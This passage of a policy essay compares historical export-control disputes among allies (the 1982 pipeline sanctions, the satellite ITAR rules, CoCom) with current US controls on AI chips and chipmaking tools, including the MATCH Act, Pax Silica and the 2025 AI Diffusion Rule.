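Britain and France ordered their companies to defy the American embargo, and Italy and West Germany also stood by their contracts. On 2 August Lord Cockfield, the British trade secretary, used a 1980 law to forbid four companies from complying. He told the House of Lords that the embargo was "repugnant in international law", and that it was unfair for Washington to keep selling grain to the Soviet Union while its allies bore the cost of sanctions (Hansard, 1982). France used its legal power to requisition a company's services and ordered Dresser France to deliver 21 compressors, even though the company's Texan parent was telling it to stop work.

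The European Community (1982) made the legal case against the rules in a protest. A state may normally regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do elsewhere, but these companies were incorporated and operating in Europe, and the Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality. It also pointed out that the United States had used the foreign-policy section of its export law, not the national-security section, and so couldn't defend the rules as protection against a threat to itself.

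When a French freighter left Le Havre with three compressors, the United States cut off Dresser France and Creusot-Loire from all American goods and technology. Within two weeks, Washington was softening its approach. The next companies to ship equipment, in Italy, Britain and West Germany, lost access only to American oil and gas equipment and know-how.

American officials disagreed about what the sanctions had achieved. The administration expected them to delay the pipeline by up to two years, but Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate hearing that a significant delay was unlikely because the Soviets could use smaller turbines. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982), record a cabinet disagreement on 9 November. Secretary of State Shultz thought the sanctions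 had hurt the project and got the allies' attention, but he expected the Soviets to finish the pipeline eventually and wanted the sanctions lifted before they did. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, argued that the sanctions were then at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies found ways round them.

Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, made the best case for keeping the controls. He said the allies would not have changed their position if the controls had not hurt them, and might return to it once the controls ended. Most observers thought Alsthom would need at least two years to replace General Electric, so there was still time to use the leverage. Baldrige answered that Alsthom would start replacing General Electric immediately if it saw the company shut out of the world market.

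Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. In an address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he announced that the allies would sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, and would tighten controls on strategic goods and coordinate their lending. France said the same day that it "was not a party to the agreement", according to Ultimate70s' *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982), a digest of New York Times reports. Even Weinberger had described the text as mostly an agreement to consider an agreement. Still, Reagan had asked for a common policy at the Ottawa summit in 1981 and got nothing, so the sanctions probably did achieve something, though it was small compared with the dispute they caused.

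The dispute left both sides somewhat cautious. In November 1984 Britain and the United States agreed to consult about such cases, and by March 1986 London had raised about 20 of them with Washington (Hansard, 1986). Britain had been willing to defy Washington over turbines, but a British official paper held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation advised against reviving the quarrel, because Britain gained more than it gave in defence, nuclear and intelligence exchanges with the United States.

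### Satellites, from 1999

In the late 1990s, critics accused American satellite makers of helping China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export list back to the State Department's weapons list, effective March 1999. The rules for that list, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), covered parts as well as whole satellites and applied to sales to allies. A French manufacturer that used an American component might need the State Department's approval to sell its satellite abroad.

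Some European buyers and builders began to avoid American parts. Alcatel, a French company, announced an "ITAR-free" satellite, one without controlled American parts. Its market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review. The American share fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to a study cited in *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported a much steeper fall, of 30 percentage points in 2000 alone, to 45%.

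According to the trade magazine Via Satellite (2000), it might be impossible to say exactly how much of this the rules caused. The magazine also reported that worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, so companies were competing for less work. A later Via Satellite article (2008) also blames outsourcing. CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2008) points to the spread of know-how and to governments in Europe, Japan, China and India that had decided to build up their own industries.

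A rough calculation supports the sceptics. The Space Review estimated from conversations with executives that buyers outside China had avoided American suppliers in three to six contracts since 1999. If the world ordered 15 large satellites a year, a fall of 22 percentage points over four years would be about 13 satellites, so even six lost contracts would explain less than half of the fall. Lost sales to China would explain some of the rest. The Space Review estimated the total loss, including sales to China, at $2.5–6 billion.

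It is also hard to say how much the rules improved security. They kept American satellites and parts away from Chinese rockets, but a satellite without American parts could still go up on a cheap Chinese launcher. One manufacturer complained to Via Satellite, in *ITAR* (2008), that this gave its foreign competitors an advantage. The rules were meant to keep business and knowledge from China's rocket industry, but they gave satellite makers in other countries a reason to buy launches from it.

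In a January 2013 law, Congress let the president undo the change, and most commercial satellites went back to the Commerce Department's list in 2014. William Reinsch, who had run export controls at Commerce under President Clinton, had already doubted that the customers would return. "This is market share that is permanently lost," he said in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

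### CoCom, 1949–1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the allies' joint system for keeping strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* calls it a gentlemen's understanding, rather than a treaty, among the NATO countries except Iceland, later joined by Japan and Australia. The members agreed on lists of goods, and each applied them under its own law. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc needed every other member to agree to an exception.

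Unanimity protected each ally from being undercut. If Britain refused to sell a computer to Moscow, it knew that France couldn't openly get permission to sell the same one. The unanimity rule also made the system slow to tighten, since one member could block a new control. Members kept some discretion over what counted as strategic. Hardt and Gold report that in December 1981 France approved the sale of electronic controls for the Siberian pipeline without referring it to CoCom, though it first changed the order to exclude certain computer technologies.

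The system could become stricter when the members agreed on the threat. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions, according to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The settlement of the pipeline dispute also included promises of stronger CoCom controls. CIA director William Casey considered that a tremendous achievement, while Weinberger thought the promises contained nothing new.

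CoCom's worst known failure came in the 1980s. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-guided milling machines for making propellers (Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*). Better propellers make submarines quieter and harder to find. The main argument against relying on partners is that one company in a country with weak enforcement can undermine controls for which everyone else has given up sales. But an American ban on American exports wouldn't have stopped these sales either, because the machines came from Japan and Norway.

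Some members of Congress wanted to punish the two companies. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* reports that the European Community called such penalties "discriminatory" and that American officials hoped stricter joint rules would make them unnecessary. CoCom met in Versailles in January 1988 and discussed an American plan for every member to increase its penalties for violations. Congress still imposed sanctions that year, but they were weaker than they might have been. According to *The Return of Export Controls*, the American armed forces relied on the companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles.

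Exporters still lost business under joint controls, but these controls caused less resentment. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) found that American industry's worries about export controls stemmed almost entirely from rules that the CoCom partners didn't share. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more members, none of which can veto another's sales.

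### Substitutes and time

| Case | Time an ally needed for a substitute | How long the restriction lasted | What the restricting side gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrets | 5 years 9 months from decision to test | 12 years | Some protection for work done after 1946 |
| Pipeline | At least 2 years for French rotors (estimate) | 5 months for the rules on foreign companies | Disputed delay, a pause in new gas contracts |
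| Satellites | About 6 years for Alcatel's share to double | 15 years | No American parts on Chinese rockets |
| CoCom | Members had no need of one | 45 years | Joint controls on the Soviet bloc, with leaks |

The allies that could replace American technology fastest were those that had worked with it most closely. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, and Alsthom already held a licence for General Electric's rotors. Close cooperation makes it harder for a government to use access as leverage, because its partners learn skills that could later let them do without that access. A government that cuts off these partners also loses their help.

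A restriction does most of its good early, while the other side has no substitute, and most of its harm later. Baldrige made this argument for lifting the pipeline sanctions in November 1982, before Alsthom had replaced anyone. The satellite rules lasted long enough for competitors to establish themselves, and repealing the rules couldn't undo that. Three cases don't prove a general pattern, but they suggest that a government should compare how long it plans to keep a restriction with how long its allies would need to develop an alternative. If an ally would need two years, a six-month restriction with a firm end date gives it much less reason to start.

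Allies could also respond without building a substitute, so an official who considers only whether an ally could build one will underestimate that ally. In 1947, years before it had a bomb, Britain had ore that the Americans needed. In 1982, European governments had legal authority over the factories.

None of these disputes broke NATO or any other alliance, much as Snyder would have predicted for a world with only two superpowers. The damage was mostly limited to the allies' dealings over the technology concerned. But these are famous quarrels, and they may make controls look more harmful to alliances than they were, since historians have less to write about when an ally quietly accepts a restriction.

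### Where the comparison with AI fails

In 1982 the French government could requisition compressors because they were in France. If an American company runs a model on servers in Virginia, the French government has nothing to requisition, and the company can cut off every user in France within minutes. The British law of 1980 would help little, because an order to ignore American rules works only on a company that has the product in Britain. Allies are therefore weaker in a cut-off than they were in the pipeline dispute, unless they already hold a copy of the model.

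AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. The bomb that Britain tested in 1952 still helped it win back American cooperation in 1958. An ally that took six years to match a frontier model of 2026 would end up with an obsolete one, so it would have to keep spending to catch up, which makes hedging more expensive. Rapid change also shortens the useful life of a restriction, because rivals may reach the same capability in a year or two whatever the allies do.

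In 1946 the American government owned the bomb project, so no company lost customers when Congress stopped the sharing. Frontier models belong to private developers that want foreign sales, so their position is closer to General Electric's in 1982. That year the US Chamber of Commerce warned that applying export controls abroad would damage America's reputation as a reliable supplier. AI developers can make the same argument, and an ally can negotiate with them directly. But a developer can withdraw a model for its own reasons, so an ally has to judge the company's reliability as well as the government's.

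The danger of leaks is greater for AI than it was for the bomb. Fuchs could hand over designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Washington therefore has a better reason to withhold weights from an ally today than it had to withhold reactor designs in 1946. It has a much weaker reason to stop an ally from using a model that stays on American servers, an option that didn't exist for nuclear weapons.

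CoCom's method is also hard to copy for AI. Its members could list which milling machines they controlled, and a customs officer could open a crate and check. A general-purpose model can't be described this way. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker, and testers may discover new skills after its release. Allies would have to agree on how to test models before they could agree on which ones to control.

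## Choosing between acting alone and acting with partners on chips

Chips and chipmaking machines, unlike AI models, are easy to list and count. A government that wants to keep them from a rival has to decide whether to restrict its own companies at once or wait until other suppliers join. To decide, it can list who can supply the item, estimate how much of the withheld supply others would replace, check whether partners have the legal power to act, and then weigh the speed of acting alone against the durability of joint controls.

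### Suppliers and substitutes

The list of suppliers has to be specific, because a country may dominate one type of machine and make none of another. With the list and an estimate of replacement, the effect of a restriction is easy to calculate:

share denied = share withheld × (1 − fraction replaced)

If a country supplies 40% of a buyer's needs and competitors replace 75% of what it withholds, the country denies the buyer 10% of those needs (0.40 × 0.25; all figures here are illustrative). If a group of countries supplies 90% and competitors replace 10% of what it withholds, the group denies 81% (0.90 × 0.90). A country that is the only maker of a product with no substitute can deny 100% without partners.

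The same arithmetic shows why partners tend to wait for one another. The group's 90% might consist of 40% from the United States, 30% from the Netherlands and 20% from Japan. If only the first two restrict sales, and others replace half of the missing 70 points, the buyer loses 35%. If Japan also joined, the loss would rise to 81%. But if Japanese companies supply 30 of the 35 replacement points, staying out raises their sales from 20 points to 50. The last partner to join adds the most to the buyer's loss and gives up the most sales, so it can demand a lot in return.

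### What partners can legally do

A partner may be willing to help but lack the legal authority to do so. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* compares American powers with those of the main chipmaking allies.

| Power | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence for a listed item | Yes | Generally yes, even for items that no international agreement covers |
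| Block sales to a named company | Yes, through its Entity List | The EU has to use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| Control a sale because of what the buyer will make | Yes, including advanced chips | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Control foreign-made goods | Yes, through the foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

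Most allies built their export controls around international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom. Its members, including Russia, must all agree to add an item, which can take three years. The founding document also rules out controls aimed at a particular state. An ally that wants to restrict exports of chipmaking tools to China therefore has to use its national powers. CSIS concludes that most allies have enough power to impose some controls, so when they don't match American controls, unwillingness or weak enforcement is often part of the reason.

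### The price of waiting

Talks take time, and a buyer that expects a ban will stock up during them. Suppose the buyer needs 100 machines a year, the talks take one year, and the buyer gets 60 extra machines during that year. The table shows how many machines short the buyer would be after three years, using the earlier figures of 10% and 81%.

| What the first country does | Partners agree after a year | Partners never agree |
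|---|---|---|
| Restricts at once and holds no talks | – | 30 |
| Talks first | 102 | −40 |
| Restricts at once and keeps talking | 112 | −30 |

If talks succeed, the group denies the buyer 81 machines in each of the last two years. Subtracting the 60 extra machines the buyer stocks up on during the talks leaves 102. If talks fail, the first country acts alone for two years and denies 20 machines in total, so the buyer ends up with 40 more than it needed. In the top row there are no talks to warn the buyer, so it doesn't stock up.

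With these numbers, negotiating first is better than acting alone only if partners are at least about 50% likely to agree. Over two years instead of three, a government would deny only 21 machines even if talks succeeded, compared with 20 if it acted alone. It therefore has less reason to wait if the technology will soon be obsolete.

Restricting sales at once while talks continue looks best, but only by 10 machines, while the difference between successful and failed talks is 142. The advantage would disappear if moving first annoyed partners enough to make agreement 7 percentage points less likely. It would double if moving first made agreement 7 points more likely, perhaps because partners saw that the country was willing to hurt its own companies. The effect of a first move on partners therefore matters much more than the sales it blocks in the meantime.

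### The American controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, without waiting for its allies. The rules also required American citizens and companies to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if every item involved was foreign. According to CSIS, an American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

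The United States was close to being the sole supplier of AI chips, and it left the worst early gap in the controls itself. Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips, which the Commerce Department later judged to be nearly as good for training AI models. Washington closed this gap only in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which shook American stock markets in January 2025, on chips sold while the gap was open. It reportedly trained an earlier model on chips stockpiled before October 2022. Allied cooperation wouldn't have stopped DeepSeek from getting either set of chips.

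Chipmaking machines were very different, because Dutch and Japanese companies sold to the same Chinese factories as the Americans. The exception was extreme-ultraviolet lithography, where ASML had no competitor and Washington had already stopped sales to China without a rule of its own. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, one such machine was bound for China during President Trump's first term and contained too little American technology for Washington to block it. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch then let the export licence lapse, and China, with no other supplier, got none of the machines.

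### How Japan and the Netherlands joined

In 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly made a deal on the next tier of machines. That June the Netherlands issued a regulation requiring licences for chipmaking equipment it had not previously controlled, using an article of EU law that lets member states restrict unlisted goods on public security grounds. Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 foreign trade law. The United States had persuaded Japan to act after exports of such equipment to China surged, according to *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026). Some Japanese politicians and executives worried about provoking Beijing and harming companies that relied on Chinese customers.

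Washington then acted first again in 2023, restricting two more ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i. These use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light and print somewhat coarser patterns than the most advanced type. The Dutch government aligned its rules with the US ones in September 2024 and took over the licensing, according to Asia Financial's *China Slates US After Dutch Bow to ASML Chip Curbs Pressure*. Reinette Klever, the Dutch trade minister, said her government had made the decision "for our safety".

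The Dutch twice followed an American restriction, each time within about a year. This is the best evidence that moving first can lead partners to follow. But the Netherlands is only one partner, and it had stopped the most advanced machines from going to China before the United States had any rule that covered them, so it might have followed without the pressure.

### How the foreign direct product rule grew

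In 2020 the Trump administration used the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American tools or software, against the Chinese company Huawei. In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip, a category that included chips made abroad with American tools.

A Japanese machine that etches silicon falls under American law if the small chip controlling its pump was made in a Taiwanese factory using a few American machines. This applies even if no American company helped design, build or sell the etching machine. CSIS notes that this definition covers effectively every chip on earth.

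The December 2024 rules exempted machines exported from countries whose controls the United States considered equivalent to its own, including Japan and the Netherlands. These countries issued their own licences. In terms of the formula, the rule let the United States claim the whole group's 90% on paper, while the exemption gave the main suppliers a reason to apply the controls themselves. This mattered because American officials can't inspect crates at a Dutch airport, so they depend on Dutch customs officers and the exporter's records to know what it shipped.

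### What the controls cost partners

ASML's business in China did well in the first years. Chinese buyers' share of its equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. They were buying the DUV machines that the rules still allowed. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 of these machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The buyers had plenty of warning from the American restrictions of October 2022 that allied restrictions might follow.

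China's share of ASML's net sales then fell to 29.1% in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Not all of the decline is due to the controls, since a factory that bought three years' worth of machines in 2024 needs fewer in 2026. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States depend on China even more than ASML does. All three use Chinese sales to help pay for the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese competitors.

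China has also pressured the governments. Tan Jian, its ambassador to the Netherlands, warned that China "won't just swallow this". In July 2023, days after the Dutch government issued its rule, China announced that it would require export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. It has since adopted many of the powers in the American column of the table above, including some control over foreign-made goods. A company like ASML could one day have to break Chinese law to obey American law.

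Moving first allowed the United States to stop American companies from helping China's most advanced factories years before Wassenaar could have acted, and it got Dutch and Japanese rules within about nine months. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, now makes AI processors on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines with a yield of only about 40%, against the usual 80%, according to industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times. It must therefore process twice as many wafers for the same number of working chips. But this handicap comes largely from the lack of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch had withheld since 2019, so the 2022 controls explain only part of it.

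### The MATCH Act

The dispute between Washington and The Hague in late 2026 is over the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced it in the House on 2 April. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors for the House bill. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the Senate version with the Republican Jim Risch and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer.

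The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give American officials 150 days to persuade allied suppliers to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. The House committee's text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allows 240 days and an extension of up to 60. If an ally still hasn't matched the American controls by then, the Commerce Department would have to apply its own to that ally's machines. It could claim jurisdiction over a machine with any American content at all, restrict the American components inside it, or withdraw existing exemptions.

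The controls would cover a wide range of machines sent anywhere in China, including immersion DUV lithography machines. They would be stricter for factories linked to five Chinese companies: Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt from the countrywide ban. If an ally wrote its own rules with the "same practical effect", Washington could lift its controls on that ally's exports. If the ally later weakened its rules, Washington would have to reimpose its controls within 60 days. The House version would expire after five years.

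Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence package. The act was not yet law on 4 December because both chambers still had to pass the package, which they have done every year for half a century. Congressional leaders had not released the final text, but people familiar with it said it included a change that helps the toolmakers. Earlier versions would have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the new one, they said, requires it to get American permission.

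That change could be worth billions. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, estimated that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That is €4.6–4.9 billion a year, based on the company's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. The actual loss now depends on how many licences Washington grants.

### Why the Netherlands objects

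The Dutch government accepts that China shouldn't get some of these machines, but wants to decide which ones case by case. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that he opposed the bill's extraterritorial reach and was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. If it passes, he intends to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which cites Reuters. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

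Sjoerdsma also said it "doesn't add up" that the United States asks allies for tighter controls while still allowing some advanced AI chips to go to China. He had a point, since Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. But the AI Overwatch Act, in the same defence package, may soon weaken his complaint. It would stop Nvidia from selling China chips of its Blackwell generation or better for at least 18 months, though the ban wouldn't cover the older H200.

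The House text gives allies another reason for suspicion because it bars the Commerce Department from using the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. Calcara and Meyers argued that American export controls now protect industry as well as security, and this bill includes both purposes. Supporters can reply that the clause is only meant to ensure fairness, since Applied Materials already has to obey American controls and will lose customers to a Dutch or Japanese competitor that doesn't.

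European officials say the White House has helped little. When they complained, they were told that the bill was Congress's idea, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said publicly that allies should discuss and agree on export controls, not impose them, but he privately urged ministers to be less vocal to avoid a backlash in Washington. Japan has been quieter, and sources there have the impression that the sponsors may give way on some of the broader provisions. Ricketts said no when asked whether he would soften the bill to protect European industry.

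Some American opposition is about preserving the president's freedom to negotiate, not about sparing allies. Amuse on X argues that Trump already has the power to pressure the Dutch, and that Congress would limit him by deciding in advance what he may accept from them. An ally might offer something more valuable than identical controls, such as a promise to keep spare parts from certain factories. Under the "same practical effect" test, the president couldn't accept that offer unless it had the effect Congress required.

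### Pax Silica

While Congress was drafting a deadline, the State Department was building a coalition by invitation called Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things that AI requires. It first met in Washington in December 2025. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the group, explained that the G7 and G20 weren't agile enough.

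The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the group's members as of late June 2026: the United States, Argentina, Australia, Britain, Costa Rica, the EU, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* reported 24 signatories a few months later. Taiwan takes part but has not signed.

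Members have few obligations. The founding document is a declaration of intent and doesn't bind them as a treaty would. They share no list of controlled goods, and none has promised to refuse a sale that another has refused, which was the core of CoCom. The benefits are also modest so far. In The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026), an Emirati minister said membership would speed up American security reviews of his country's investments. Helberg has promised faster customs handling for members' AI goods that pass through Panama.

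The group took a small step towards joint controls on 15 November, when ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration. They reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, which means each country still decides for itself what to restrict. They also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, security hubs, and security and resilience, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

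Neither the Netherlands nor the EU signed. The ten signatories are the United States and the nine countries that were first to join Pax Silica or were next in line in January, as listed in Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*. The Netherlands and the EU may therefore be missing because they joined later, not because of the MATCH Act. Whatever the reason, ASML's home country is outside the part of Pax Silica meant to do the detailed work.

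### Whether a deadline helps

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that every further month of talks between allies lets Chinese factories stockpile more chipmaking machines. CXMT and YMTC have already bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, and they did so while allied governments were talking. The machines stay in use for many years, so a late agreement can't undo the sales.

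A deadline would also discourage partners from waiting for one another. In the earlier example, Japan could raise its sales from 20 points to 50 by staying out. If Japan knows that Washington will restrict its machines in 240 days anyway, it gains little by waiting. A deadline may even help allied ministers, who could tell Beijing they had no choice. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, describes the bill as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls.

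These are good arguments, but the one about stockpiles also counts against the bill. Chinese buyers have known about the bill since April 2026. If it becomes law at the end of December, the House version's deadline would fall in late August 2027, or late October with the extension, so buyers would have had at least 16 months to buy machines. Both versions require officials to prevent stockpiling if they extend the deadline, but neither explains how officials could do so while the machines are still under Dutch or Japanese law.

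Servicing is harder to stockpile. According to IO+, yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, so control over servicing could still limit what China does with machines it already has. The United States most needs Dutch cooperation on servicing, because the engineers work for a Dutch company. A ban on servicing could also backfire. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that a Chinese competitor might hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and learn from them.

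Opponents add that tighter controls will push China to build its own machines. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking-equipment market has grown from under 10% in 2021 to over 25% in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein. As they grow, these suppliers would replace a larger fraction of the blocked machines even if every ally joined the controls. But more foreign sales probably would not have prevented their growth, because it happened in the same years that ASML was selling China record numbers of machines. A stronger objection is that ASML and Tokyo Electron would have less to spend on staying ahead if they lost Chinese revenue.

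Even the bill's Senate sponsors call a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". Allies could reach one faster by first agreeing on a temporary freeze. Each government would require licences from the same day and hold sales to China at their normal level during the talks. In the three-year example, a freeze that cut stockpiling from 60 machines to 10 would leave the buyer 152 machines short instead of 102 if the talks succeeded, and 10 short instead of 40 ahead if they failed. The Dutch and Japanese already have the legal power to do this, as they showed in 2023. They would be more likely to use it if Washington accepted the same limits on Nvidia.

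## Sorting partners into tiers: the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

A ban on selling AI chips to China does little good if a Chinese company can buy them through a subsidiary in another country. A week before it left office, the Biden administration tried to close this route with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted the partners the administration trusted most.

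### Three groups of countries

BIS favoured 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could keep buying the best chips without a licence. They only had to certify that they wouldn't pass the chips on to outsiders, or rent out enough of them for an outsider to train a frontier model.

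The most restricted tier contained Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 of these countries. BIS would refuse nearly all applications to send them chips. Every other country fell into a middle tier, where companies could buy chips up to a national cap.

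### The cap in chips

BIS set the caps in units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,824. Each capped country could install 790 million units over 2025–27, enough for about 50,000 H100s or 25,000 chips twice as fast. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis alone had about 200,000 chips, four times the number of H100s a capped country could install in three years.

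There were also ways around the cap.

| Route | Limit in the rule | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Validated company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Validated company, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

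Small orders needed no licence and didn't count towards the cap. Thirty separate buyers could have brought 51,000 chips into a country every year this way, though in clusters too small to train a frontier model.

A data-centre company in a capped country could get far more chips by applying for validated status, which meant accepting American security conditions and a review by several agencies. BIS intended these companies to stay about 12 months behind the size of cluster needed for the most advanced models. Judging by xAI's Colossus cluster, the lag would have been a little longer, since a validated company couldn't have reached 200,000 H100s until the third quarter of 2026, at least 15 months after xAI did.

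A separate route let companies from the United States and the favoured countries build data centres almost anywhere. They could put up to 25% of their computing power outside the favoured group and up to 7% in any one capped country, while American companies had to keep at least half of theirs at home. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's own cap. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) kept the company's allowance separate from the national cap. Poland would have had enough computing power, but American companies might have owned much of it, which would have done little to reassure a government worried about being cut off.

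### Model weights

BIS also restricted the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A developer needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and BIS would normally refuse one for a company based outside the favoured group. Companies from favoured countries could store weights almost anywhere if the building met certain security conditions. BIS exempted freely downloadable models and any closed model less capable than the best downloadable one, since anyone could already download a better model.

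The control extended to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. A French developer that trained such a model in Paris would have needed American permission to give the weights to a Brazilian company, and probably wouldn't have got it. But BIS put no new limits on using a model over the internet, so a Brazilian ministry could still have sent questions to a model hosted in Virginia. The June 2026 order prevented that kind of use for two of Anthropic's models.

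### A line through the EU and NATO

Ten EU members were in the favoured group. Perkins Coie's list of barred countries contains no EU member, so the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, were in the capped group. BIS favoured 12 of America's 31 NATO allies and capped the other 19. Goods normally move freely within the EU, but a German company would have needed an American licence or validated status to move a few thousand chips from Leipzig to a data centre in Wrocław.

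BIS gave two criteria for including a country in the favoured group. Its government had to have taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further interests shared with the United States. BIS didn't explain why Spain met these criteria but Portugal didn't. Poland, which spends a larger share of its income on defence than any other NATO member, couldn't tell from the rule what more it should do to qualify.

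Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day of the announcement. They argued that selling chips to the EU without limits was in America's economic and security interest, and that the EU was an economic opportunity and posed no security risk. The capped group also included Switzerland and Israel, which have strong technology industries.

### The case for the caps, and against

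The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. It also expected developers to build much larger clusters by the end of the decade, and wanted them in places where theft was unlikely. The caps also gave Washington leverage over data-centre security, because a company has more reason to pay for guards and secure hardware if it gets up to 320,000 chips in return. Since nobody can recall stolen model weights, this is a serious argument for anyone who cares about AI safety.

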